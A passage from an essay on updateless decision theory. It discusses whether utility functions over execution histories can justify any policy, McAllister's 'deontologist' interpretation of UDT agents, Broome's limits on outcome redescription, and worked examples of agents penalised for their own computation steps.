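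The charge applies to whole policies too. Let f be any policy, however foolish, and let U be 1 if the agent returns f(X) on every input X it receives in any of the programs, and 0 otherwise. Following f then has an expected utility of 1, the maximum possible. A policy that differs from f on one input has an expected utility of 0.7 if there is a 30% chance that some program calls the agent with that input. A policy that differs from f only on inputs that never occur also gets 1, but it behaves exactly as f does in every program. So every policy maximises the expected value of some utility function on histories.

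In the debate about whether advanced AI systems will pursue goals, Rohin Shah argued that maximising some utility function doesn't make a system goal-directed, since all behaviour maximises one and not all behaviour is goal-directed. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that just twitches on the ground, whose utility function could be 1 whenever it does what it in fact does. AI Impacts still argues that pressure towards coherence pushes agents towards goals. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* likewise accepts Shah's argument as sound but argues that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals.

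Valuing returned numbers does not by itself avoid the charge that the theory can justify any policy. The program `return 1 if agent() == 2 else 0` makes returning 2 the best action, and one could write a similar program for any other policy. The theory has more content if the world program is fixed and utility must depend on its final state. Then no utility function could explain why an agent strongly preferred to steal the $50 in `wallet()`. Valuing execution histories removes this constraint, because a utility function can then reward theft as easily as penalise it.

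If any utility function on histories is allowed, watching an agent reveals little about its values, because "it values doing exactly what it did" always fits. This is less of a problem when UDT is used to choose actions, because the designer specifies U first. If U is the number of dollars won in Newcomb's problem, the agent should take one box, and an agent that takes both has made a mistake, even though its choice would maximise a different U.

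### UDT agents as deontologists

*UDT agents as deontologists* (McAllister, 2010) describes the UDT agent in a way that could be criticised as empty. McAllister asks what the agent could be thinking when it pays in counterfactual mugging, knowing that it will get nothing in return. It might regard all possible worlds as equally real, or regard only one as real but still care about the others. McAllister suggests instead that the agent cares only about the actual world, and only about whether its act there is "right", meaning that the act maximises a fixed function the agent's builders gave it. McAllister calls such an agent the ultimate deontologist because it judges the act itself and is indifferent to the consequences that actually follow.

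If the agent thinks this way, nobody can really mug it. It loses $100 but gains the satisfaction of having done the right thing, which is all it wants. A predictor that asked it to give up utility instead of dollars would fail, because whatever the agent chose would maximise its utility.

McAllister offered this as a way to interpret the agent, not as a change to UDT. After criticism from Nesov, McAllister restricted the interpretation to separable utility functions.

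Commenters objected that one could interpret any agent this way. For example, an algorithm that adds 1 to its input also does the "right" thing whenever it returns the input plus 1. Another wrote that this interpretation puts the whole agent in an "opaque box" and labels it as an approved way to compute, which does not help anyone understand how the agent decides. A further objection was that how an agent chooses need not be related to what makes it happy. An agent could always take the first option it is offered and still be happy only when it gets the million dollars.

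These objections seem right to me as far as values are concerned.

The reading fits agents with different attitudes to theft. Suppose an agent can stop two strangers from stealing $50 each, but only by stealing $50 itself. If U subtracts 30 for every theft, stealing lowers U by 30 and refusing lowers it by 60, so the agent steals. If U subtracts 30 only for thefts the agent chooses, stealing lowers U by 30 and refusing doesn't lower it, so the agent refuses. Most people would call only the second agent a deontologist, but on McAllister's reading both are, because each maximises its own function.

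### Which differences may count

Broome answers the emptiness problem by limiting how outcomes can be redescribed. Baccelli and Mongin quote his principle that two outcomes count as different exactly when some difference between them would justify a preference. Mamou describes an alternative Broome also considered, which lets one split outcomes as finely as one likes but requires indifference between them if their differences give no reason for a preference.

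The alternative is to require U to give equal values to histories that differ only in irrelevant ways. This suits Dai's scheme better, because histories are already as finely divided as they can be. Nobody has a reason to care whether `wallet()` adds to the agent's balance before or after it subtracts from Ann's, but there is a reason to care whether the agent earned the money or stole it. A utility function that rewards an agent for twitching exactly as it does would fail this requirement, unless someone could explain what was good about the twitching.

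Redescribing outcomes in this way preserves the axioms, but it creates a problem for followers of David Hume, which Broome discusses in *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993). Hume held that it is not irrational to prefer the destruction of the world to the scratching of one's finger. A moderate Humean accepts any single preference but requires a person's preferences to be consistent with each other. Broome argues that this position is unstable, because consistency rules out nothing unless redescription is limited, and limiting it makes some preferences irrational on their own, which a Humean denies.

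UDT places no limits on U, so it is Humean in this sense. Under UDT, Slepnev's agent that wants to make a paperclip's description more probable is as acceptable as one that wants to prevent suffering. A designer who adopts Broome's principle has to add a theory of which preferences are reasonable, because UDT doesn't supply one.

Baccelli and Mongin report an objection by the philosopher James Dreier. Even if someone else can think of a good reason for Maurice's choices, Maurice may not have had it. He might not have noticed that his preferences went in a circle. Dreier would ask him whether he prefers staying at home, having turned down Rome, to going mountaineering. Nobody could offer Maurice this choice, but his answer would show whether he distinguishes the two ways of staying at home.

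Mamou replies that this test is neither necessary nor sufficient. Someone might make the same three choices for a different reason, such as feeling homesick in Rome if she knows she could have stayed at home, and she may fail Dreier's test despite having that reason. In Mamou's view, decision theory assumes that a description of the options captures everything relevant to the agent, and a separate theory would be needed to determine when a description is legitimate.

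In UDT, the designer has already answered Dreier's question by writing U, which gives every history a value. The answer can affect what the agent does. Suppose Maurice first decides which of two friends to phone, and one will offer him Rome while the other will offer him the mountains. With the utilities in the table, he phones the first friend, turns down Rome and stays at home (worth 4) rather than phoning the second and going mountaineering (worth 2). But this test is not decisive either, because a defender could split the histories again according to whom Maurice phoned.

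### The agent's own steps

A world program's execution history includes the agent's own computation, so U can also depend on how the agent reaches its decision. For example, a judge might want to reach a verdict by weighing the evidence, and a mathematician might want to discover a proof rather than look it up.

A preference about how a result is reached is easy to express if the agent's output affects its later reasoning. Suppose a program calls an agent to choose between looking up a theorem's proof and working it out, then calls the agent again to carry out its choice. Looking it up takes 20 steps and working it out takes 300. Knowing the proof is worth 10, discovering it is worth another 5, and each step subtracts 0.01. Working it out is worth 10 + 5 − 3 = 12 and looking it up is worth 10 − 0.2 = 9.8, so the agent chooses to work it out.

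The steps that lead to the agent's present decision are much harder for it to take into account. UDT1 compares what would happen if S returned one string or another. But S's code is fixed, and on a given input it goes through one sequence of steps and returns one string. If S returns 1, no run of its code on that input returns 2, so it is unclear what steps S would take in a history where it returned 2.

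Philosophers have raised a similar problem for functional decision theory, a relative of UDT due to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. *On Functional Decision Theory* notes that the theory has the agent suppose that a mathematical function returns a value it does not return, without explaining how to work out the consequences. It suggests supposing instead "I am the kind of agent who chooses A", which is at least possible, since some agents do choose A. But if such agents also think differently, this supposition would change the agent's reasoning steps as well as its choice.

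An example with a cost for thinking, which applies Dai's definitions but is not Dai's own, shows why this matters. Suppose S gets 10 for returning 1 and 9 for returning 2, minus 0.01 for each step it takes. Its code has a shortcut that returns 2 after 50 steps in easy cases. Otherwise, S compares its options and returns an answer after 300 steps. The present case is not easy, so S is making the comparison, but its mathematical intuition may imagine returning 2 in two ways:

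| What S imagines | Steps | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Returning 1 after the comparison | 300 | 10 − 3 = 7 |
| Returning 2 after the comparison | 300 | 9 − 3 = 6 |
| Returning 2 by the shortcut | 50 | 9 − 0.5 = 8.5 |

If S holds its steps constant and changes only the answer, it returns 1 and gets 7. The penalty for thinking is the same for both answers, so it doesn't affect the choice. If S instead reasons that returning 2 would mean the shortcut had applied, it returns 2 and expects 8.5, but gets 6 because it has taken 300 steps.

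### Charging Slepnev's agent for its questions

Slepnev's agent in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* does not have to imagine its own steps, because the easy proofs treat its answer as an unknown and don't depend on how the agent computes it. These proofs no longer work if the score depends on those steps. In another invented example, the world program returns 10 if the agent returns 1 and 9 if it returns 2, minus 0.01 for each question the agent asks the oracle. The agent first asks whether the formal system proves that it does not return 1. If so, the chicken rule makes it return 1 immediately, for a score of 9.99. Otherwise it asks more questions and scores less.

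To prove any other score for returning 1, the formal system would have to prove that the chicken rule does not apply, which means proving that a certain statement has no proof. An inconsistent system proves every statement, so proving that one statement has no proof would also prove the system's consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

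A proof that returning 1 yields 9.99 would not help. If the agent also had a score for returning 2, that score could be at most 9, because a higher one would lead to a proof that the agent does not return 2, which would trigger the chicken rule. The agent would therefore return 1, but only after several questions, so it would get less than 9.99 and the system would have proved something false. So if the system is sound, at least one action has no provable score, and the agent gives up.

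One repair is to have the agent always ask the same number of questions, say 100, before acting on any of the answers. This is possible if there are finitely many scores to ask about. A short proof about the agent's code then shows that the charge is always 1, so returning 1 yields 9 and returning 2 yields 8. The agent returns 1, as it would have without the charge.

A penalty on computation steps can still affect the choice if it covers steps that come after the comparison. Suppose writing out the answer 1 takes 200 steps, each penalized by 0.01, and writing out the answer 2 takes almost none. With the penalty, returning 1 yields 7 and returning 2 yields about 8, so the agent returns 2. The last few lines of the agent's code are enough to prove this.

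An agent that wants to think less has to decide how much to think before it has finished thinking. Sen gives this as another reason the act of choosing matters, since people may have to choose before they have finished judging. Dai's UDT2 lets the agent choose which program to become. With the earlier numbers, a program that returns 2 after 50 steps is worth 8.5 and one that returns 1 after 300 steps is worth 7, so the agent should become the quick program. But if choosing takes 100 steps, the agent gets only 7.5. It can't avoid those steps by choosing differently, though its designer could have avoided them by building the quick program directly.
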